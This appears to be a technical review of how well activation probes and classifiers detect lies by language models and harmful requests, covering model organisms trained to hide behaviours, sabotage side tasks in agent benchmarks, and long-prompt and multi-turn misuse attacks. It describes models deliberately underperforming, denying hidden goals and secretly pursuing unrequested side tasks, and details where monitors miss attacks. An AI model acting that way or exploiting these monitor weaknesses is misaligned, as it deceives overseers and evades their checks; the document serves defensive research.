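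Another workaround is to test detectors on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show some behaviour. But training a model to produce false statements doesn't guarantee that it believes the opposite, and checking whether it does raises the original problem again.

Cooney and colleagues combined the two approaches. They surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 new organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. These organisms cover seven hidden behaviours, such as treating every user as female, inventing citations on AI safety, or underperforming on maths questions asked in English. Each organism openly discusses its hidden behaviour in its reasoning but denies it in its reply.

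To verify the beliefs, they discarded every test reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. That was not enough, because the training data included reasoning, so a model might recite a belief without holding it. For the gender and maths organisms, they added tasks unlike the training data, in which the belief matters but nobody mentions it. In one task, the model translates into French a first-person sentence whose word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms behaved according to the trained belief in 60% of such cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. For the other four behaviours, they checked only the reasoning.

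The male version of the "gender secret" model from Liars' Bench assumed a male user in only 49% of the same cases. Its denials may therefore not always have been lies, which could explain some of the poor probe scores in that setting.

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on the organisms:

- a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that judges the whole transcript, including the reasoning;
- the instruction-pair probe from Apollo Research, which reads the reply;
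- a new "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether it has just lied;
- a classifier that asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses only the probabilities of its answers.

Every method except the judge had a threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca replies. The table gives medians and includes results on prompted lies by the same Qwen models for comparison. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of honest replies that are not flagged.

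| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

From the definition of balanced accuracy,

$$\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR} = 2\times\text{balanced accuracy}-1$$

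A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 flags lies only 4 percentage points more often than honest replies. The instruction-pair probe has an AUROC of 0.75, so its scores separate lies from honest replies better than its balanced accuracy suggests, and part of its failure comes from a threshold that doesn't suit these replies.

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because of how they selected the replies. They kept only those whose reasoning reveals the model's belief, and the judge reads that reasoning.

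They also produced the gender behaviour with a system prompt, to test whether fine-tuning had lowered the probes' scores. The instruction-pair probe still performed near chance, so it fails on this kind of denial whether the model is fine-tuned or prompted to make it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors of prompted lies on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. All four tended to do better on models that ranked higher on a general capability index, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. The models the researchers trained to lie all have 27 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for trained lies. Even for prompted lies, the best single-layer detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the models tested.

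### Actions that contradict the words

Another workaround is to study deception "in the wild". Smith and colleagues see some promise in studying agents, which act as well as talk. An agent that does one thing and reports another gives better evidence of its beliefs than two conflicting statements. But Smith and colleagues warn that natural cases are often harder to interpret than constructed ones, and that current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

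*Telling FIBS* tests its probes on agents in two collections of computer tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In honest runs, the agent has only its main task, and in the others the researchers also instruct it to complete a hidden side task that the user did not request. A language model marks the step at which the side task begins. That step and all later ones count as real cases. Earlier steps, and all steps of honest runs, count as benign.

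On SHADE-Arena, the researchers insert the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each step. The probe scores the inserted answers "yes" and "no" separately, and the alarm score is the difference between the two scores. Anything about the context that raises both scores equally cancels out.

The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language-model monitors that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The advantage was clearer at an FPR of 1%, where a probe that pools information across the layers and tokens of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the real cases than a monitor built on another open model, Kimi K3.

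The labels here are unusually reliable, because the agent's actions contradict the inserted "no". But the agent was following an instruction to carry out the side task, so its deception was not spontaneous. The probe could also score higher by detecting the secret instruction itself. The steps before the side task partly guard against this, because they count as benign even though the instruction is already present. But the benign steps from honest runs lack the instruction, so detecting it could still help the probe.

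The researchers set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the same benign steps on which they reported results, so the FPR is 1% by construction. For BashArena, they switched to a narrower question about "a hidden side task" because less specific questions caused false alarms in long runs. A developer who doesn't know what form sabotage will take may have trouble choosing such a question.

### The same denial from two models

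*Telling FIBS* also covers lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. It uses seven of the organisms from Cooney and colleagues and one new one. Two organisms can deny the same goal in the same way when only one of them is lying. The researchers removed the reasoning before computing the activations. In one such comparison, their most flexible probe, a small transformer, had an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

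This design rules out the wording shortcut that inflated scores on the Liars' Bench knowledge reports, but it compares two different models, so the probe might be detecting which model is answering rather than whether it is lying. A second design keeps the model fixed and asks it about its own hidden goal and about goals it doesn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the maths organism. In this design, the questions differ between lies and honest denials, so the probe might be detecting differences in wording, which the first design rules out.

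A much simpler method did as well as the probe. The researchers asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, versus 0.908 for the probe.

The new organism steers business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, but behaves normally with free users. It tells both groups that it has no such goal. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe flags 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users does not believe it has the goal. They give a similar explanation for the probe's low score on the maths organism, and report that the AUROC there rises to 0.93 once the conversation contains an example of the hidden behaviour.

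They may be right, but this explanation uses the probe's scores to correct the labels it is being tested against. The maths organism had the strongest evidence of belief in Cooney and colleagues' tests, and *Telling FIBS* kept only lies that a monitor had already flagged from the model's reasoning. If a low probe score can still count as evidence that the model was sincere, no result could show that the probe misses lies.

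Two more tests use models that were not specially trained to keep secrets. One uses models developed in China, which sometimes repeat official positions on politically sensitive questions and sometimes answer truthfully. On all but the smallest model, the probes separated the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled each answer by whether it was false, not by whether the model being tested believed it. The researchers also left out the answers Haiku was unsure about.

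The other test gives the model a hint that contradicts the answer it normally gives to a multiple-choice question. A model that follows the hint may come to believe it, just as Gemini may have believed it was Qwen. But the probe scores a follow-up question about whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint, and that question has a true answer whatever the model now believes. The probe was almost perfect on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, and so were the models' own reports.

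### Lies told under temptation

The remaining workaround is to train detectors on easy cases and hope they also work on hard ones. Smith and colleagues point out that confirming this takes labelled hard cases, though they don't predict that it will fail. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested transfer between the two kinds of deception, in both directions, on Llama-3.1-70B. Each scenario states a fact, and the user asks about it. In the instructed version, the system prompt orders an honest or a deceptive answer. In the spontaneous version, the system prompt only supplies a motive. For example, the model compiles a factory's safety logs after a failed guard has injured a worker, and reporting the failure would bring heavy fines. GPT-4.1 Mini then labelled the spontaneous replies as honest or deceptive.

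The results below are averages over three runs at layer 35.

| Training lies | Test lies | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| instructed | instructed | 1.000 | 100% | 0% |
| spontaneous | instructed | 0.999 | 100% | 4% |
| spontaneous | spontaneous | 0.981 | 91% | 4.2% |
| instructed | spontaneous | 0.918 | 82% | 3.5% |

Probes transfer far better here than on Liars' Bench, though not equally well in both directions. Probes trained on spontaneous lies catch every instructed lie, but probes trained on instructed lies miss 18% of spontaneous lies, twice the share missed by probes trained on spontaneous lies. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that detects it can also detect more obvious cases. Another possible explanation is that the judge's noisier labels made the probe less likely to rely on details of the setting.

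How well a probe trained on instructed lies detects spontaneous ones also depends on choices, such as the layer, that a developer could hardly make without labelled spontaneous lies. The best probe was trained on the last token of the prompt and applied to the tokens of the reply. In one run, its balanced accuracy was 0.873 at layer 35, but only 0.638 at layer 30 and 0.500 (chance) at layers 20 and 25. A different probe, trained to classify types of deception using instructed replies, correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

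A system prompt that assigns a role and states the downside of honesty comes close to inviting a lie, so the doubts about role-play apply here too. DolusChat's prompts similarly give the model a role and a sensitive fact. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used DolusChat to study probes that select replies for expert review during training. To collect lies in the models' own words, they added instructions such as "Please be deceptive in your response," but 27% to 29% of the resulting lies came from prompts without any such instruction.

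A test that pools requested and unrequested lies can hide a failure on the unrequested ones. If both kinds are compared with the same honest replies, the pooled AUROC is the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by each kind's share of the lies. With 28% unrequested lies, a probe that ranks requested lies perfectly and scores 0.80 on the others has a pooled AUROC of

$$0.72\times 1.00 + 0.28\times 0.80 = 0.944$$

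A threshold that catches 70% of all lies might catch only the requested ones and miss every lie that nobody asked for. A result that pools different kinds of lies should therefore also give the true positive rate for each kind.

The probes trained and tested on the same version of DolusChat had AUROCs above 0.98 on every model. On models with more than a billion parameters, they flagged fewer than 3% of truthful replies at a TPR of 90%. False alarms rose sharply when the training and test data didn't match. Probes trained on replies written by other models flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama's own truthful replies at high TPRs. Probes trained on MASK flagged over 30% of truthful DolusChat replies on Qwen models at a TPR of 90%.

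### What separates the favourable results from the unfavourable ones

Part of the difference comes from the metric. On Cooney and colleagues' model organisms, the instruction-pair probe looks useless by balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold and mediocre by AUROC. *Telling FIBS* relies largely on AUROC, and sets most of its thresholds on benign cases identical or close to those in the test. Thresholds set on Alpaca might have produced much worse rates.

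Training data explains more. The FIBS researchers kept the models, probe designs and labels fixed while increasing the training set from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, and AUROC on SHADE-Arena was still rising at the largest size. Goyal and colleagues had found no such benefit from adding more instructed lies of a single kind. Even the smallest FIBS training sets drew on all 28 families, so the experiment shows that more data helps when the data is already varied, but it does not measure how much variety itself helps.

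How well a probe works also depends on the model. Probes trained on FIBS scored far lower on the smallest model of each family. In models at 2 billion parameters, rewording the follow-up question changed a probe's AUROC on SHADE-Arena by up to 0.33, but in models with 9 billion or more, the change was at most 0.06. Many of the unfavourable results on Liars' Bench come from the older Llama-3.3-70B, which Cooney and colleagues found to have a limited ability to report on itself.

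Finally, the favourable studies tend to have cleaner labels. In the sabotage tests, the agent's actions show that what it said was false, and Luikham dropped replies that the judge could not assign to one type of deception. Removing doubtful replies makes the labels more reliable, but it may also remove the ones that are hardest for a probe to classify. None of the tests, favourable or unfavourable, includes cases that clearly meet Smith and colleagues' definition of strategic deception, so they do not show how well a probe would detect it.

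### How wrong labels change a false-positive rate

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 replies labelled honest, of which 100 are really lies. A probe with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% flags 9 of the 900 honest replies and 80 of the 100 mislabelled lies. The tester counts 89 false alarms and reports an FPR of 8.9%, nearly nine times the true rate. In general, if a share $\eta$ of the negatives have the wrong label,

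$$\text{measured FPR} = (1-\eta)\,\mathrm{FPR} + \eta\,\mathrm{TPR}$$

This assumes that the mislabelled lies are as easy to detect as other lies. The wrong labels give a better detector a higher measured FPR. With the same 10% of wrong labels and the same true FPR, raising the TPR to 95% raises the measured FPR to 10.4%, while a useless probe that flags 1% of everything has a measured FPR of 1%.

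Mislabelled lies also raise any threshold chosen from the same data, just as unnoticed real cases in a sample of live traffic do. For a measured FPR of 1%, the probe can flag only 10 of the 1,000 replies. Even if it ranks every lie above every honest reply, all 10 flags go to mislabelled lies, so it catches only 10 of the 100 lies, a TPR of 10%.

If the developer knows the share of wrong labels and the TPR, they can correct the estimate by solving the formula for the true FPR. The result is sensitive to small errors in the assumed share. When the actual share is 10%, assuming 10% gives an FPR of 1%, assuming 9% gives 1.9%, and assuming 11% gives 0.1%.

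Errors in the opposite direction matter less. If 10% of the replies labelled as lies are really honest, the measured TPR falls from 80% to 72.1%. It therefore helps to know which way a judge errs, as well as how often. On 120 replies that Luikham labelled by hand, the judge agreed 85% of the time on fabrication and 82% on omission. It labelled as honest only one reply that Luikham considered deceptive, and it sometimes counted an answer as an omission for leaving out unnecessary details. Its mistakes therefore seem to be mainly honest replies labelled as lies.

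Labeling errors can also make an FPR look too low. Suppose a probe flags 20 of 1,000 honest replies because they sound evasive. If the judge mislabels 10 of those 20 as lies for the same reason, only 10 false alarms remain among 990 negatives, and the measured FPR is about 1% instead of 2%.

Measuring a low false positive rate (FPR) requires extremely clean labels. For a probe with a TPR of 80%, one mislabelled lie in every 1,600 negatives adds 0.05 percentage points to the measured FPR, which might be the entire rate allowed for a monitor of rare cases. Wrong labels at the 0.74% rate estimated for FIBS would add about 0.6 points. Rereading the negatives that the probe flags would remove most of these errors where a reader can recognise a lie, but it would not help where a model denies having a hidden goal.

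## Offline tests on production-like prompts

An expert can usually tell from reading a prompt whether it asks for help with a cyber attack, so tests of misuse probes avoid most of the labelling problems of deception tests. They can also include real prompts from ordinary users. Kramár and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind, using probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's prompt. Because these probes classify only the request, an alarm is not evidence about whether Gemini would have complied or what it intends.

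### Training, threshold and test data

The training set has 3,175 prompts. Security experts selected and labelled the attacks. The ordinary prompts came partly from real traffic on one Google product, with personal information removed, and partly from data used to train Gemini. The validation and test prompts came from a different product's traffic. The researchers set the thresholds on validation prompts unrelated to coding and tested them only on coding prompts, a kind of traffic not used to set them.

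Three further groups of test prompts make the task harder. The hard negatives are harmless security questions, such as requests to check code for vulnerabilities. The synthetic multi-turn conversations either start harmlessly and become malicious over several turns, or look similar but stay harmless. Only 41 of the training examples were multi-turn attacks. The long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens and surround a coding question or a harmful request with code from public repositories. The researchers trained probes on long prompts in only one experiment.

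They chose each threshold to minimise

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight mentioned earlier (50 for ordinary-traffic false alarms, 5 for misses, 2 for hard-negative false alarms). According to the paper's overview of its splits, the validation data contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The weight of 2 therefore had no effect on the thresholds and mattered only when the researchers scored the probes on the test data.

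With the other two weights, the rule accepts up to ten percentage points more misses to avoid one point of false alarms. This sounds lenient towards attackers, but the weights apply to rates, and benign prompts vastly outnumber attacks. In the cost formula from the discussion of thresholds, a ratio of ten means that

$$\frac{c_F\,(1-\pi)}{c_M\,\pi} = 10$$

One missed attack then counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and as much as 10,000 false alarms at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Judging how severe the rule is requires an estimate of how common attacks are.

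Kramár and colleagues first used a weight of 1 for misses and raised it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. The table shows how much this changed their preferred probe's results. The weights determine the threshold and which training run is chosen, so both may differ between the columns.

| Error rate | Weight of 1 for misses | Weight of 5 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
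| False alarms, single-turn hard negatives | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| False alarms, long benign prompts | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Missed short attacks | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Missed long attacks | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 39.38% | 26.25% |

If one short prompt in 10,000 were an attack, precision would be about 3.8% with the first weighting and 1.3% with the second. The researchers also study cascades that pass uncertain prompts to a language model.

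### Why long prompts break probes

A toy example shows how length causes two opposite failures. Suppose harmless tokens score −1, except for one in 50,000 that is a chance peak and scores 5, and an attack contains a passage of 60 tokens that each score 3. The threshold is 0. The table compares three ways of turning token scores into a prompt score, assuming the short prompts contain no chance peaks and the long ones contain 18 isolated peaks.

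| Prompt | Mean | Maximum | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short benign, 100 tokens | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Short attack, 100 tokens | 1.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Long benign, 900,000 tokens | −0.9999 | 5 | −0.4 |
| Long attack, 900,000 tokens | −0.9996 | 5 | 3 |

All three methods classify the short prompts correctly. On the long ones, the harmful passage barely changes the mean. Lowering the threshold to −0.9998 would separate these two prompts, but real benign prompts differ from each other by far more than 0.0003. The maximum gives the long benign prompt the same score as the attack, so no threshold can separate them. A test on short prompts would not reveal this problem, because only 0.2% of benign 100-token prompts contain a chance peak.

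The same failures appear in the results for Gemini. The first three columns of figures are false-alarm rates, and the last two are miss rates.

| Classifier | Ordinary short | Hard negatives | Long benign | Short attacks | Long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 6.04% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
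| Rolling-window attention probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 5.37% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.04% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The mean linear probe catches most of the short attacks but misses nearly all the long ones. Its overall results may understate what linear probes can do, because the researchers tuned their training setup for larger probes. On other datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work. But poor tuning cannot explain the difference between short and long attacks, because both results come from the same probe.

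An attention probe takes a weighted average, but the average still covers the whole prompt. If the probe in the toy example gave each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful passage would still have only about 6% of the total weight, and the prompt would score roughly −0.75. The real attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

The MultiMax design avoids this dilution. Each of its several "heads" learns its own way of scoring tokens, and the design adds up the highest token score from each head. The version with 20 heads missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long benign prompts, while a version with fewer heads flagged 7.76%. Each extra head adds another maximum that a token scoring high by chance can raise, although these designs' results also vary greatly between training runs.

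Averaging scores across tokens before taking the maximum doesn't help if the average covers too few tokens. One linear probe used a moving average that gave half the weight to the newest token. It flagged 13.55% of the long benign prompts and 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations.

The trade-off between mean and maximum already appears in much shorter texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares the two for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) from the model's internal states. When the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUC points on Mistral-Nemo and from 2.8 to 4.6 points on a 70-billion-parameter model, but shrank slightly on an 8-billion-parameter model. These results favour the maximum for longer texts, but AUC doesn't measure how many harmless texts would cross a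 threshold set on shorter ones.

### The rolling-window attention probe

McKenzie and colleagues introduced a probe that uses the highest sliding-window average, under the name "max of rolling means". Kramár and colleagues combined this with an attention probe. A small neural network first transforms the activation of each token into a shorter vector $y_j$. A head then computes a score $v_j$ and a weight $a_j = e^{q\cdot y_j}$ from that vector, where $q$ is learned. For every window of ten tokens, the head takes the weighted average, and its output is the highest one:

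$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

The probe has ten heads by default. Harmless code thousands of tokens away cannot dilute a harmful passage, because the sums cover only ten tokens. An isolated peak raises the score less than it would under a plain maximum. In the toy example, the average is only −0.4. But the learned weights can partly undo this protection. If the head gives the peak token 90% of the weight in its window, the average rises to 4.4. Peaks can also occur close together, for example in a file that implements encryption.

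The rolling-window probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long benign prompts. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better, missing 1.34% and flagging 1.17%, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The activations of prompts with up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory, so the system has to keep moving data in and out. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends partly on how often a developer expects to retrain.

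The probe labelled AlphaEvolve comes from an automated search of about 2,500 designs, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a program and the system kept the versions that scored best. The final probe reached similar error rates after training on short prompts, but the validation score that guided the search was based partly on long prompts, according to an appendix. The rolling-window probe is therefore stronger evidence that a good design can handle long prompts without any long examples.

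The long test prompts are also artificial. Each is a request attached to a large body of code, but a real user might upload legal files or several months of chat. If chance peaks are more common or more clustered in such texts, the false-alarm rate could be higher.

### Hard negatives and ordinary traffic

The rolling-window probe flags 6.71% of single-turn hard negatives, almost ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts, and 11.48% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Using a full language model as the classifier evidently does not remove the difficulty, since a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash flags 14.09% of the single-turn hard negatives and 19.67% of the multi-turn conversations, though only 0.3% of ordinary prompts.

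Hard negatives can have little effect on the overall FPR. If they make up 1% of benign short prompts and the rest resemble the ordinary test traffic, the overall rate rises from 0.70% to 0.76%. But people who send them get false alarms far more often. A security student who asks ten such questions has about an even chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. If a company uses the model to run a security course, nearly all its traffic might be hard negatives, and its FPR would then be close to 7%. Developers should therefore report the FPR for hard negatives and for ordinary traffic separately, and estimate how common hard negatives are.

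Vocabulary is one likely cause of these errors. In examples from *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), several probes gave too much weight to a few alarming words and so misclassified players' discussions of game strategy as real harmful intent. A probe designed to use evidence from more of the text classified these discussions as harmless. Requiring broader evidence could make a short harmful passage in a long prompt harder to detect, so a developer would need to test such a probe on prompts of that kind too.

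In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues weight a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as a point on hard negatives. They regard occasional alarms on hard negatives as acceptable, which is easier to defend if an alarm does not block the user.

### How precise the error rates are

Many of these percentages rest on a handful of errors. The published rates fit a test with 149 single-turn hard negatives, 61 harmless multi-turn conversations, 812 long benign prompts and 231 long attacks. On those numbers, the rolling-window probe's results have roughly the following 95% intervals:

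| Test set | Errors | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn hard negatives | 10 of 149 | 6.71% | 3% to 12% |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations | 7 of 61 | 11.48% | 5% to 22% |
| Long benign prompts | 10 of 812 | 1.23% | 0.6% to 2.3% |
| Long attacks | 7 of 231 | 3.03% | 1% to 6% |

The large failures are still clear, since sampling error cannot explain 229 misses among 231 attacks. Small differences between the better probes are much less certain. The attention probe raised no false alarms on the long benign prompts, but its true FPR there could still be almost 0.4%. The set of ordinary short prompts is far larger, at 33,132 examples, so it can support claims about much lower rates, at least for coding prompts from that one product.

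Results also vary between training runs, because each run starts from random weights determined by a number called a seed. The researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points and a median of 0.3. The choice of design mattered more, since with median seeds the best design had a weighted error of 2.5% and the mean linear probe had 6.4%.

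For many designs, other seeds did much better on the test data than the selected one. For one design, the selected seed had a weighted error of 4.5% and the best seed 2.2%. A validation set without long prompts does not directly measure how well each seed handles them. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mixture of validation data might close some of the gap between the selected and best seeds.

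Their published error bars for the probes estimate how much the result would change with another 100 seeds, while those for Gemini as a classifier estimate the effect of the limited test set. Neither covers both sources of error. The intervals are also wide, and most of the operating points in the comparison of cost and accuracy overlap. The researchers found no significant difference between the AlphaEvolve and rolling-window probes, but both clearly beat the mean linear probe.

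The overall weighted scores also call for some caution, and the separate error rates are a better guide than rankings based on those scores. Applying the stated weights to the rolling-window probe's nine published error rates gives 4.2%, but the paper reports 2.64%. The researchers may have included more datasets or weighted some differently, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. They also chose the rolling-window probe as their preferred design after comparing results on the test data, so its reported error rates are probably slightly too low.

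### A probe trained only on synthetic prompts

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe only on synthetic text and tested it on existing datasets. The probe is meant to detect high-stakes interactions, where the model's actions or output could have serious real-world consequences. A plea for medical advice can count as high-stakes, as can a request for help with a crime, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has done something wrong.

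To create the training data, the researchers had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations with the same kinds of people and the same general subject. In one situation from an example pair, a class discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and in the other, a class loses interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send. The researchers varied the language, length, tone and style so that none of these would predict the label. The resulting dataset has about 8,000 messages.

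A classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. On the test datasets, a similar classifier did far worse than the probe, which suggests that the probe had learned more than a list of alarming words. But the probe was still sensitive to some of those words. It classed a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

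The six test datasets cover conversations with harmful requests, use of software tools, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, social-media posts about mental health, and prompts in several languages that try to provoke harmful replies. The tool-use data is synthetic, and the other five datasets are natural text. Their average lengths range from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 in the training data. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. In a manual check, the researchers agreed with its labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.

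The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on the six test datasets. The baselines were language models either prompted to do the classification or fine-tuned on the same synthetic data. The probe did about as well as medium-sized models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using roughly a millionth of the compute. The best baseline was Llama-3.3-70B with a carefully chosen prompt, though the paper gives its average AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another.

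The probe compares less favourably at a low false-alarm rate. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model baseline caught 55%. Some of the test sets are too small for such a strict limit. The doctor–patient set has only 43 low-stakes examples, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of 2.3%. Researchers also usually choose the threshold for such figures from the test labels, and a threshold fixed beforehand could have a quite different false-alarm rate.

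Two choices in building the test sets make the results hard to apply to deployment. McKenzie and colleagues discarded texts that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 out of 10 for stakes, though many errors would probably occur on these borderline cases. They also kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts and had no separate sample of ordinary user messages. This matters because many of the probe's false alarms on the mental-health posts were very short remarks without context, such as a question about the schedule, which would be common in real chats.

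Further training on 32 labelled examples from a test dataset's development split improved the probe considerably, and with more examples it surpassed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison did not include a language model fine-tuned on the same examples, so it doesn't show that probes adapt better than language models. Training on the synthetic data first helped even with 256 of these examples.

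Half of the added examples were high-stakes. Collecting 16 such cases from live traffic may be easy, because people often ask chatbots about health or money. If a probe's target appears in only 1 in 10,000 exchanges, a random sample would need about 160,000 exchanges to contain 16 cases. Developers of misuse probes would therefore have to search for examples or keep using synthetic ones.

### Coverage matters more than whether the data is synthetic

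The mean performed very differently in the two studies. It was among the best methods for detecting high-stakes interactions, where the max of rolling means did worse on most datasets, but it failed completely on Gemini's long prompts. Text length and what the probe is meant to detect can explain both results. The stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole text, and the longest test set in the high-stakes study averaged about 800 tokens, but a harmful request inside 900,000 tokens of code is a tiny part of the text.

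Training on real data did not guarantee that a probe would generalise. The Gemini probes were trained on real traffic and attacks selected by experts, but several designs still failed on long prompts, which were missing from the training data. The high-stakes probe was trained only on synthetic messages, yet it worked moderately well on much of the natural text.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) supports this reading. It simulates two developers, one who knows only the concept to detect and one who can also describe the expected traffic. The amount of training data a probe needs depends on how many kinds of case the data must cover, not on how hard each kind is, so adding thousands of messages of a familiar kind would do little to help the probe with a kind that is missing.

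The Attention Tracker, a related method, shows how much a detector's performance can drop when the data used to build it doesn't cover the kind of prompts it is tested on. It detects hidden malicious instructions in a text by monitoring selected attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, with heads selected on synthetic data from GPT-4, the method had an average AUROC of 0.97 on a set of single-turn prompts but only 0.57, close to chance, on AgentDojo, a test in which AI agents carry out tasks with tools.

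For long prompts, the rolling window partly made up for the missing training examples, but for multi-turn attacks it did not. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of these attacks, and the attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 14%, so the conversations evidently contain information that the probes fail to use. The training data included just 41 multi-turn attacks, so adding more kinds of conversation seems the obvious next experiment.

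Synthetic benign examples are also better suited to training a probe than to measuring its false-alarm rate. The paired situations in the high-stakes data train a probe to respond to the stakes rather than the subject. Random traffic would do this poorly because most of it resembles neither class. Measuring how often the probe fires on ordinary users requires a sample of real traffic, with long prompts and questions from security students in their real proportions.

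## Flag rates measured on live traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran a safeguard meant to keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with weapons of mass destruction on the model's real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues call this a shadow deployment, which usually means that the system's decisions don't affect users. A linear probe screened every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them, or 55,000 per million, to a second classifier that uses more compute. The whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or about 500 per million.

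### How a cascade decides

The second classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, that Anthropic fine-tuned for this task. It reads the text of the exchange rather than Sonnet's activations. For the exchanges it receives, the system computes a weighted sum of the two scores, both taken before the sigmoid:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

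A harmless score from the second classifier doesn't always prevent a flag. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0. If the probe scores an exchange at 2 and the classifier scores it at −4, the weighted sum is −0.7 and the exchange passes. If the probe's score is 4 and the classifier's is still −4, the sum is 0.4 and the system flags the exchange.

The weighted sum helps most when the two classifiers make different mistakes. In a toy example, each classifier's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are centred on 0 for harmless exchanges and 3 for harmful ones. At an FPR of 0.05%, either classifier alone catches 39% of the harmful exchanges. An equal-weight average catches 57% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 83% if the errors are independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores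 did with each other. They measured this on attack attempts, so it is weak evidence about whether the probe and the text classifier raise false alarms on the same harmless exchanges.

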